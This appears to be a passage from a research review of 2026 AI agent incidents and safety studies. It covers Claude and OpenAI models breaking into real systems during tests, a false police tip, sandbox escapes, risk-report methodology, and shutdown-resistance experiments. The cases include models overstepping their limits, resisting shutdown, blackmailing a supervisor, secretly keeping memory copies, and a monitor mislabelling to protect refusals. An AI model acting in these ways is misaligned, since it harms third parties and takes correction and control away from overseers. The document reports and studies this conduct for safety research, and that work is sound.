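OpenAI faced calls to disclose more as soon as it announced its role. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as the outside investigation.

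OpenAI limited that investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed date from 7 July or later. They therefore examined the week of the attack in depth, but not the training in which agents first built a message board or the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. The agreed scope also excluded whether the safeguards were effective, how OpenAI had handled the warnings, whether its planned fixes were adequate, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

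OODA Loop's *What Happened* makes the criticism most sharply, arguing that the behaviour began in models still in training, "without the excuse" of a hacking test, and that OpenAI then trained models on the results. The dates support the first claim. OpenAI disclosed the May events in its own report and admitted that training reinforced similar behaviour, but no independent party has confirmed its account. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and weren't tasked with checking it.

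The investigation was substantial, within its limits. The researchers took no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data, and they estimate that they eventually had data on a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board that week. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, apart from the places they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

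The researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the text because there was far too much for three people to read in six days. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The researchers found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. Their counts of messages and agents are probably more reliable than their findings about motives and deception, which depended more heavily on the model's judgement.

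Later disclosures suggest that the question about a wider pattern was the most important omission. On 28 July OpenAI reported finding a small number of other cases in which its models had used exposed credentials on outside services. On 7 September *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported an incident that OpenAI hadn't made public. By late September the company had notified dozens of third parties about its models' activity, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The cases included bypassed access controls and unwanted posts on other people's websites. OpenAI still considers the Hugging Face incident the most severe, but it hasn't finished reviewing past activity. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) records that other AI companies have also disclosed incidents of their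 own since July.

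## Anthropic's search for incidents and its risk report, 2026

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. It found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The break-ins dated back to January 2026, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed any of them at the time. On 14 August, between its first findings and its last, the company published a report in which it rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low.

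### From 141,000 runs to 481 million transcripts

A transcript records a model's instructions, its written reasoning, the commands it issued and the results. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search, which covered transcripts of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. The search began on Thursday 23 July, and that day reviewers found signs that models had reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the same day and identified three incidents on the Friday. On the Monday it notified the three affected organisations and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. Neither of the two affected organisations it could reach had noticed the intrusion.

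Anthropic had relied on AI agents for the search in order to work quickly, and the agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. The runs contained a fourth incident, the one from January.

Anthropic then collected roughly 481 million transcripts from its Frontier Red Team (which probes models for dangerous abilities), reinforcement learning, many tests unrelated to hacking, and agents working under other agents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

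Most of this material came from testing and training, so the result is a poor guide to how often customers' agents misbehave. It doesn't give a useful rate for tests either. The four incidents involved seven runs, or one in about 69 million transcripts, but an incident of this kind requires internet access, and the first scan found no sign of that in 98% of the transcripts.

### Four incidents in a supposed simulation

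In each test, a model had to break into a machine belonging to a fictional organisation and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The prompt also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. As in OpenAI's tests, the models ran without the usual hacking safeguards, so containment depended almost entirely on the machines being offline.

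| Model | How it came to attack a real system | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it | Used a security firm's leaked credentials to enter its database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took a real company for its fictional namesake | Downloaded user records and, in one run, deleted an account | In that run, the model lost access |
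| Internal research model | Looked for another target after its own shut down on schedule | Broke into an unrelated system and downloaded files | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Looked for another route after accidentally cutting off its own target | Gained administrator access and read one person's details | The model used up its budget |

Opus 4.6 tried to quit when it found that its task had become impossible, but another misconfiguration had disabled the quit command. It tried seven more times during the run. The research model had no way to quit. When Anthropic replayed that run with a way to quit and a promise of no penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that agents need an acceptable way to abandon a task.

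Anthropic is most concerned about Mythos 5. It reached the internet by its 30th action and carried on for more than 1,800. It needed an account to publish its package, and at one point it tried to get money for a phone number to register with. It had reasoned early on that publishing to the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay", but then decided that the internet was a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. Anyone could install the package, and fifteen systems did so in the hour before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages.

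### How the explanation changed

On 30 July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models they were offline, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three it then knew about, had stopped once it identified its target as real.

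By 31 August Anthropic had added two faults in the models themselves, motivated reasoning and recklessness. In its September assessment it kept both, renamed the first "biased reasoning", and conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about what they believed.

Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action. To test for it, Anthropic took the results Mythos 5 had received during its run and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised signs of the real internet at only three points, about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly but mostly didn't during the task.

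Researchers replayed the moment at which Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of them, about as often as before. An outright statement that the host was on the public internet did stop it from using that route, but it still looked for a simulated place to publish in 22% of replays.

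Reminders of the rules quickly lost their effect. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a message limiting it to the systems named in its task came immediately before its next move, but in 40% when the message was three turns old. The developers in the database cases had relied on instructions that were often much more than three turns old.

The research model's decision to stop was also poor evidence of better behaviour. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

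None of this establishes what a model believed. Its answers changed with the wording of the question, and other models graded most of the results. Tools for examining a model's internal state found only weak signs that Mythos 5 doubted its account. The replays are stronger evidence because they compare what the model did under different conditions, although each began partway through a run that had already gone wrong.

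The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that, because of the shared supplier, the problem lies in the supply chain for tests rather than in four separate model failures. The shared supplier explains how all four models got online, but not what they did there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a case with no misconfiguration, which is further evidence against a purely operational explanation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking test. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

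Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, suggests that if AI safety mainly requires operational excellence, Anthropic has some sloppy operations to fix but can probably manage it. He sees a grim outlook for every developer if the problems go well beyond that.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. It told Axios, in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, that the training pauses gave it time to set up live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Before every test, outside testers must now check that the sandbox is sealed and that the task can be solved. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. If a model is told it has no access and then finds a working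 connection, it may start to doubt everything else it sees, whereas an instruction to stay offline still applies.

Anthropic's search for a cause in training was inconclusive, but the company now calls it a mistake to have left one kind of exercise out of the released version of Mythos 5. It had trained two versions. One practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other skipped these exercises and did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company says it won't accept this kind of compromise for more powerful models.

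### How often other models do the same

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents and ran its models through them from the beginning. In one, a model can solve a hacking exercise only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted how many of 150 runs included a severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or planting malicious software. In another simulation, a model doing ordinary technical work can't finish without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox.

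| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises the improvement since Mythos 5. In the hacking exercise, though, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, two older models that had attacked real systems. The sandbox results are more convincing evidence of improvement.

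The percentages probably overstate how often a model would do harm in a fixed test, because an AI auditor ran each simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often agents doing real work face an impossible task and unclear limits. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that the situation was at least partly fake. Anthropic can't easily tell whether a model that attacks a simulated system would attack a real one, and the Mythos 5 incident shows that a model can make the dangerous mistake of believing a real situation is fake.

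Anthropic also simulated part of the Hugging Face attack. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards carried it out in 38% of runs. This suggests that flawed training exercises contribute to this behaviour. In spring 2026, Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of the exercises in its production training for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat.

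### The false police tip and other actions on real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the impact minimal.

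In most of these cases, Claude couldn't complete the task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, a tendency Anthropic calls persistence. The tasks in Anthropic's detailed examples, such as searching the web and collecting data, were unrelated to hacking. A month earlier, Anthropic had considered the behaviour in the four incidents unlikely to arise in ordinary use. That may still be true of break-ins, but Claude clearly also works around restrictions outside hacking tests.

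The sensitive form the AI model submitted was a false tip to Philadelphia police about an unsolved homicide. Detectives never saw it because a spam filter caught it, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). The filter belonged to the police, so Anthropic could not have counted on it. A more convincing tip might have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

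Anthropic took about two months to detect the tip and report it, a delay that police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. During that time, the police couldn't have known that the message came from a machine, or checked whether there were others like it. TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* reports that the police also called on AI companies to take every step needed to restrict their models.

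Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that their security and monitoring work. This would have prevented the tip, and is a stronger measure than adding another instruction to the prompt. However, imitation websites are less realistic, so they reveal less about how an agent behaves on the real web and give a model another sign that its actions have no real consequences. Anthropic thinks that clearer descriptions of what was allowed could have prevented some of the failures, but recognises that people give agents vague tasks every day.

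### The limits of searching old transcripts

A search like Anthropic's can find harm that nobody noticed at the time, including harm from before the company had suitable monitors. Anthropic's search let it warn organisations that didn't know about the intrusions, and supplied the transcripts for the replays. But a search of past activity can't stop an incident, and the January one went undiscovered for about seven months.

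Finding incidents also depends on having the right transcripts, as the gap in the July search showed. The institute discovered the British case by reviewing its own tests. If a customer runs an agent on its own systems, much of the evidence may be in the customer's logs, which Anthropic can't search.

The search could also have missed incidents because Claude never reviewed transcripts that the first scan wrongly filtered out. It's reassuring that the search found all four known incidents again, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The real chance was higher, because Anthropic knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search.

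A reviewer that receives the transcript can still misjudge it. A model's reasoning can make an attack look permitted, as happened when Anthropic tested its monitors on the Mythos 5 run. The transcript may also not show the harm. A stranger's server can look much like a target in an exercise, and only the server's owner can tell what the intrusion damaged.

The hardest misbehaviour to find is an agent quietly doing worse work than it could. The agent doesn't break into systems or contact anyone, so a search for signs of internet access would find nothing to flag. To notice the problem, a reviewer would have to know how good the work should have been.

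These limits matter for regulation because, as The Next Web points out, a company's duty to report an incident begins only once the company knows about it. A company that searches carefully will have more to report than one that doesn't search. A legal duty to report may therefore discourage searching unless the law also requires companies to keep and review transcripts.

### How a risk report argues that danger is low

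Besides searching for harm that has already happened, Anthropic writes risk reports to assess harm that hasn't. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing severe risks, requires a risk report every three to six months. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made a first attempt in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

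Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the model Claude Mythos Preview, starts its argument with six pathways, or specific ways in which the model could contribute to a catastrophe. The model could deliberately do poor work across safety research, or sabotage selected projects. It could hide weaknesses in code for later models to use, or corrupt the data that trains them. It could copy itself out of the company and operate independently, or run an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company.

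These pathways cover only part of what can go wrong with agents, because the April update excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. It would not cover an agent that deleted a company's database by mistake, however much damage that did. A low rating for catastrophic risk is therefore compatible with all the incidents described above.

For each pathway, the model has to attempt the harmful action and the attempt has to succeed:

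risk = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

The first term is estimated from evidence about the model's tendencies, which comes from tests of its behaviour, checks on its training and experience with earlier models. The second is estimated from evidence about monitoring and security. If the tests indicate a 1% chance that a model would attempt some pathway, and the safeguards would miss one attempt in ten, the risk is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

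Both estimates could be too low because they assume the model can't hide what it is doing. A model that could would look harmless in the tests and also get past the monitors. If the true figures were 10% and 50%, the risk would be 5%, fifty times the estimate. Because the same ability would defeat both safeguards, the risk estimate depends heavily on measuring how well a model can act covertly.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) puts that measurement first among its eight claims. It then argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely to have a severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. Four lines of evidence support the claim about misalignment: experience with earlier models, attempts to train misaligned models on purpose, the details of the training process, and tests of the finished models. Each alone supports at most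 "unlikely", and together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they don't all miss the same kind of misalignment.

Other claims concern misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appears only in certain situations. The report is more modest about safeguards, which Anthropic thinks would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have a hidden misalignment throughout its behaviour. The report also claims that its list of pathways is sufficient and that the risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.

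The report raised the overall risk rating from "very low" in February to "low", although Anthropic accepts that the evidence could still support the earlier rating. In April it had already described the risk as very low but higher than for previous models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the August edition covers the period up to 15 July. The search for incidents began eight days later.

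Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong. The models may have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it thinks. Their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow, and some situations may bring out worse misbehaviour than any tester has found. The summer's incidents are an example of the last. Before July, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope.

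### METR's reviews

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low in July. But they based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

The incidents make this reading plausible. The sandbox was open, testing before release had given no warning, and monitoring had missed every case. Yet Mythos 5, working unsupervised on the open internet, needed more than 1,300 actions after choosing its plan to publish one software package, which PyPI removed within the hour. A model that has this much trouble registering an account is unlikely to carry out a long, secret campaign against its developer.

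Limited capability is less reassuring than good safeguards because developers are working to make models more capable. Anthropic had made a similar admission in April, when it said that errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security were tolerable for models as capable as those it had then, but would not be for much more capable ones.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is a more serious criticism than disagreement over the rating, because a "low" rating is little evidence of safety if the method would also give it when the danger was high. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they had the impression that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

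Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of the report, so they judged Anthropic's account of its evidence rather than the evidence itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. METR made small changes after comments from the company but didn't change its conclusions.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the danger of AI systems automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If models are speeding up the research that produces their successors, later models may soon lack the limits that kept the July models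 safe.

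## Experiments on whether agents allow themselves to be shut down

As models become more capable, safety depends more on whether people can stop them. An agent might ignore a request to stop or prevent the request from taking effect. Researchers have studied this in theory and in experiments where they tell agents to shut down in the middle of a task.

### The off-switch game

An agent can achieve most goals only while it is running, so even an agent that has no survival instinct and cares only about its task has a reason to disable its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would have a reason to leave the switch alone.

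In their game, a robot doesn't know whether an action would benefit a person. The robot can take the action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to benefit the person, and switching off counts as zero benefit.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, it gets 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If it defers to a person who never makes mistakes, the person allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so the robot gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does better by leaving the off switch working.

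If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, the calculation becomes:

value of deferring = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

At e = 0.4 this equals 2, the same as acting at once. If the person errs more often than that, the robot does better by bypassing them.

When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot should defer only if the person's error rate is lower than the probability that the action is bad. If the robot is 90% sure that the action is good, the person must be wrong less than 10% of the time. If it is certain, any chance of human error is a reason to bypass the person. An overconfident agent is therefore hard to correct. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes an agent less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the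 results to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error.

The kind of error also matters. A person who approves everything never blocks a good action, but deferring to them yields 2, no more than acting at once. A user who has stopped reading permission prompts is close to this case.

The game leaves out the hardest part, building an agent whose goal is the person's benefit. An agent that values only finishing its task gains nothing when someone correctly stops it. The game also covers only a single decision, and the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's choice. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

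By contrast, a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley shows that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent someone from pressing a shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions the assumption that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button. An agent that respects people's wishes would care once someone has asked it to stop, and would take the request as evidence that continuing is dangerous. This reply, like the game, assumes that developers have made the agent care about what people want.

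Another approach is to train agents to have no preference about how long they run. Researchers have done this with simple agents that collect coins on a grid. Thorstad objects that such an agent may choose a short run as often as a long one, even when the long run would let it collect far more.

### A shutdown in the middle of a maths task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, had thirteen models request and work through maths problems one at a time. Partway through, each model learned that its next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model prevented the shutdown and then answered more problems.

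OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88–95% of runs when they had no instruction to allow it, according to Thorstad. This isn't very surprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that stopping mattered more. An instruction in the user's message to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished, but in only 2% when told that it took priority over all other instructions.

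*The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that, across more than 100,000 trials, some models resisted shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction to allow it. Contrary to what a developer might expect, models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that unclear instructions explain these results. A model told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown can't do both, and the instructions don't make clear which matters more. The researchers ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version. They used a stricter measure, counting even a brief attempt to save results before shutting down as a failure.

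| Instructions and timing | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if a notice arrives | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No advance instruction, and shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

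The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. In a small replication published by BlueDot, o4-mini's rate of interference fell from about 15% to zero, with 100 runs for each version.

The best evidence against a strong will to survive is that the greater threat of being wiped and replaced didn't reduce the model's compliance. One commenter on the article objected that the models may still have worked out that avoiding shutdown was useful, but given more weight to the explicit instruction. If so, better wording would fix only one case, and the same reasoning could still lead to other unwanted behaviour. Someone replying agreed that the models were protecting their current task, but saw no evidence in these results of a more general drive to keep running.

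That is probably the right reading of this experiment, but it is only partly reassuring, because an off switch isn't dependable if it works only when someone has written the right instruction in advance. Google DeepMind found that the clarified instructions written by Schlatter and colleagues worked less well than its own, although both were meant to remove the same ambiguity. In February 2026 Palisade Research reported shutdown resistance in a robot controlled by a language model. Explicit instructions reduced the resistance in simulated trials but didn't eliminate it.

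Thorstad also points out that resisting shutdown in the maths task did no serious harm, and that most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were made clearer came from Grok 4. These are good reasons not to infer a risk of human extinction from the experiment, but a company whose agent ran on Grok 4 would still have had reason for concern.

### Stop requests and newer models

The most recent large test covers seven models from 2026. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off recordings of agents at work at ten different points, inserted a request to stop in each of six wordings, and let each model respond. They used recordings of 50 tasks from each of two software benchmarks and 50 sessions with real developers, for a total of 63,000 tests.

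An agent may have good reason to ignore a stop request if it can't tell who sent it. The researchers therefore let the models check a digital signature to see whether the request came from their authorised operator. With this check, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% in the developer sessions. These rates are far lower than those in the maths task, but the tests differ too much for this comparison to show how much models have improved.

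The researchers also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which they hid false stop requests in files and query results that the agent read. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
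| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped when its operator asked it to, but it also stopped for most of the false requests. If an agent obeys any instruction to stop, an outsider can disable it by planting one in a file. Claude Fable 5 rarely obeyed false requests, but without a way to verify requests it also ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones. With the signature check, it obeyed every genuine request.

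Verification didn't solve the problem for every model. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models responded that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. After a warning about its budget, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On the benchmarks, most failures involved no refusal because the model just issued its next command, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them.

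The wording of the request mattered too. In the developer sessions, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop in 18.2% of tests that used a plain request to stop now. Across all seven models, the failure rate was 0.3% when the request said the team had cancelled the task. Operators can't assume that results for one wording apply to others.

Each test begins with a stop request, so it can't show whether an agent would try to avoid receiving one. A real case at OpenAI, disclosed in October 2026, came closer to showing this. An internal model working as a research assistant read in a workplace chat that a system update would shut it down. It considered setting up a job to restart itself but dropped the idea. It then saved handover notes, warned a researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key, which it used to move itself to the new system. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at the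 company, didn't consider this misalignment, but said that a model preparing for its own shutdown could make other incidents more serious.

### Blackmail in 2025 and the 2026 follow-up

Anthropic's 2025 tests of agentic misalignment are the best-known experiments on AI models threatened with shutdown. In one, Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's email, where it learned that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. According to *The Law of Stop*, leading models used blackmail in 79–96% of runs. In a deliberately extreme version, most were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life.

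Developers have since replaced the models tested in these experiments, and Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. The summer 2026 follow-up by Lynch and colleagues is better evidence about recent models. In the scenario where Gemini 3.1 Pro committed covert sabotage, each of the other eleven models delayed or changed the experiment without permission, but told the team, in between 2 and 13 of 20 runs. Such open interference is still misbehaviour, but it gives people a chance to reverse it.

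Two hand-picked transcripts from the follow-up's simulations are relevant to stopping an agent. In one run of the fraud scenario, the founder told GPT-5.5 to stop taking actions, and it later used his laptop to warn the investors anyway. Its motive may have been good, but an operator can't rely on an agent that obeys a stop order only when it approves of the reason. In another simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro had instructions to comply gracefully with a shutdown, but it first published a copy of its memory files. When the operator told it to remove the copy, it secretly kept another.

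The follow-up also gives a reason to be careful with AI monitors that can trigger a kill switch. Lynch and colleagues had models judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, that model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of calls when told that a "non-compliant" label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, and in 17% when the researchers reversed the consequence. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the 86% to 7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a label. Models from other developers showed a much smaller effect, but the transcripts concerned issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

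A monitor might similarly distort its verdict to keep the agent it was watching from being shut down. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports on research in which models used deception to try to prevent the shutdown of other models.

### How suspicion of a test affects the results

Models may behave better or worse when they treat a situation as a possible test. When Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply in the maths task, it raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge in 33% of cases. When it was instructed in advance to comply, it failed less often, but it raised this possibility in 89% of those failures. This may have encouraged resistance, because the model could treat the shutdown as a puzzle to solve.

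In the blackmail scenario, suspicion of being tested seems to have had the opposite effect. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. A perfect score can therefore partly reflect that the model recognised the test. The 7% isn't an estimate of how often the model would blackmail people in real offices either, since the scenario was still artificial and the researchers had altered the model's internal workings.

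Using recordings of real work makes a test harder to recognise. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. Their estimates averaged about 95% or higher for the benchmarks and 79% for the developer sessions, close to the 81% they gave transcripts of genuine use. But the developer sessions had averaged only 43% before the researchers added the shutdown exchange, so the exchange made them look much more like a test. The tested models may also have been better or worse at recognising a test than the two models that made the estimates.

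All these tests gave the agent its goal in the prompt or through the scenario. An agent that had acquired a harmful goal in training might resist more strongly or hide its resistance better. Low failure rates on coding tasks therefore suggest that agents rarely resist ordinary interruptions, but they are weak evidence about how an agent secretly working against its operator would behave.

### Asking an agent to stop and forcing it to stop

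In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, asked an agent running on the open agent program OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it to "confirm before acting". This had worked on a small test inbox, but in her real inbox the agent deleted email without her approval. The real inbox was so large that the program had to shorten the agent's history, and Yue says this removed her instruction.

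Willison (2026) describes screenshots in which Yue asks the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it is doing. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, but it kept issuing commands to delete email. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent stopped only when she killed all its processes there. It is less clear how much email was deleted. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds of deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them.

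A typed request works only if the model notices it and acts on it. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured these two steps separately by giving agents a routine server check and sending a halt order partway through. When the order appeared in the output of a command, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never acknowledged it in 20 runs. When it appeared as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20. They didn't stop in any of the 40 runs, and issued about 2.5 more commands on average. On the same task, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs.

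Munirathinam then compared asking agents to stop with forcing them to, using six models on a simulated task. When the models could decide whether to stop, they did so in 28 of 120 runs (23%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of those. When a program outside the model ended the agent loop as soon as the stop order appeared, the agent stopped in all 120 runs. This follows from the design, because the model never gets another turn. More usefully, the experiment showed that the program worked with six real models and never stopped an agent by mistake in 60 runs without an order.

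Most of these models are old, and newer ones obey stop requests far more often. But Biyani and colleagues found a 1.4% failure rate in developer sessions. At that rate, about 14 of every 1,000 agents would carry on after a request to stop, and OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents running in July.

Forcing an agent to stop doesn't cancel jobs it has scheduled elsewhere. The operator also has to revoke the agent's access, as the keys left behind in OpenAI's network showed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tamper-proof stop mechanisms that let operators slow, pause, isolate or terminate an agent. Whoever controls the environment should also undo the effects of the agent's actions where necessary.

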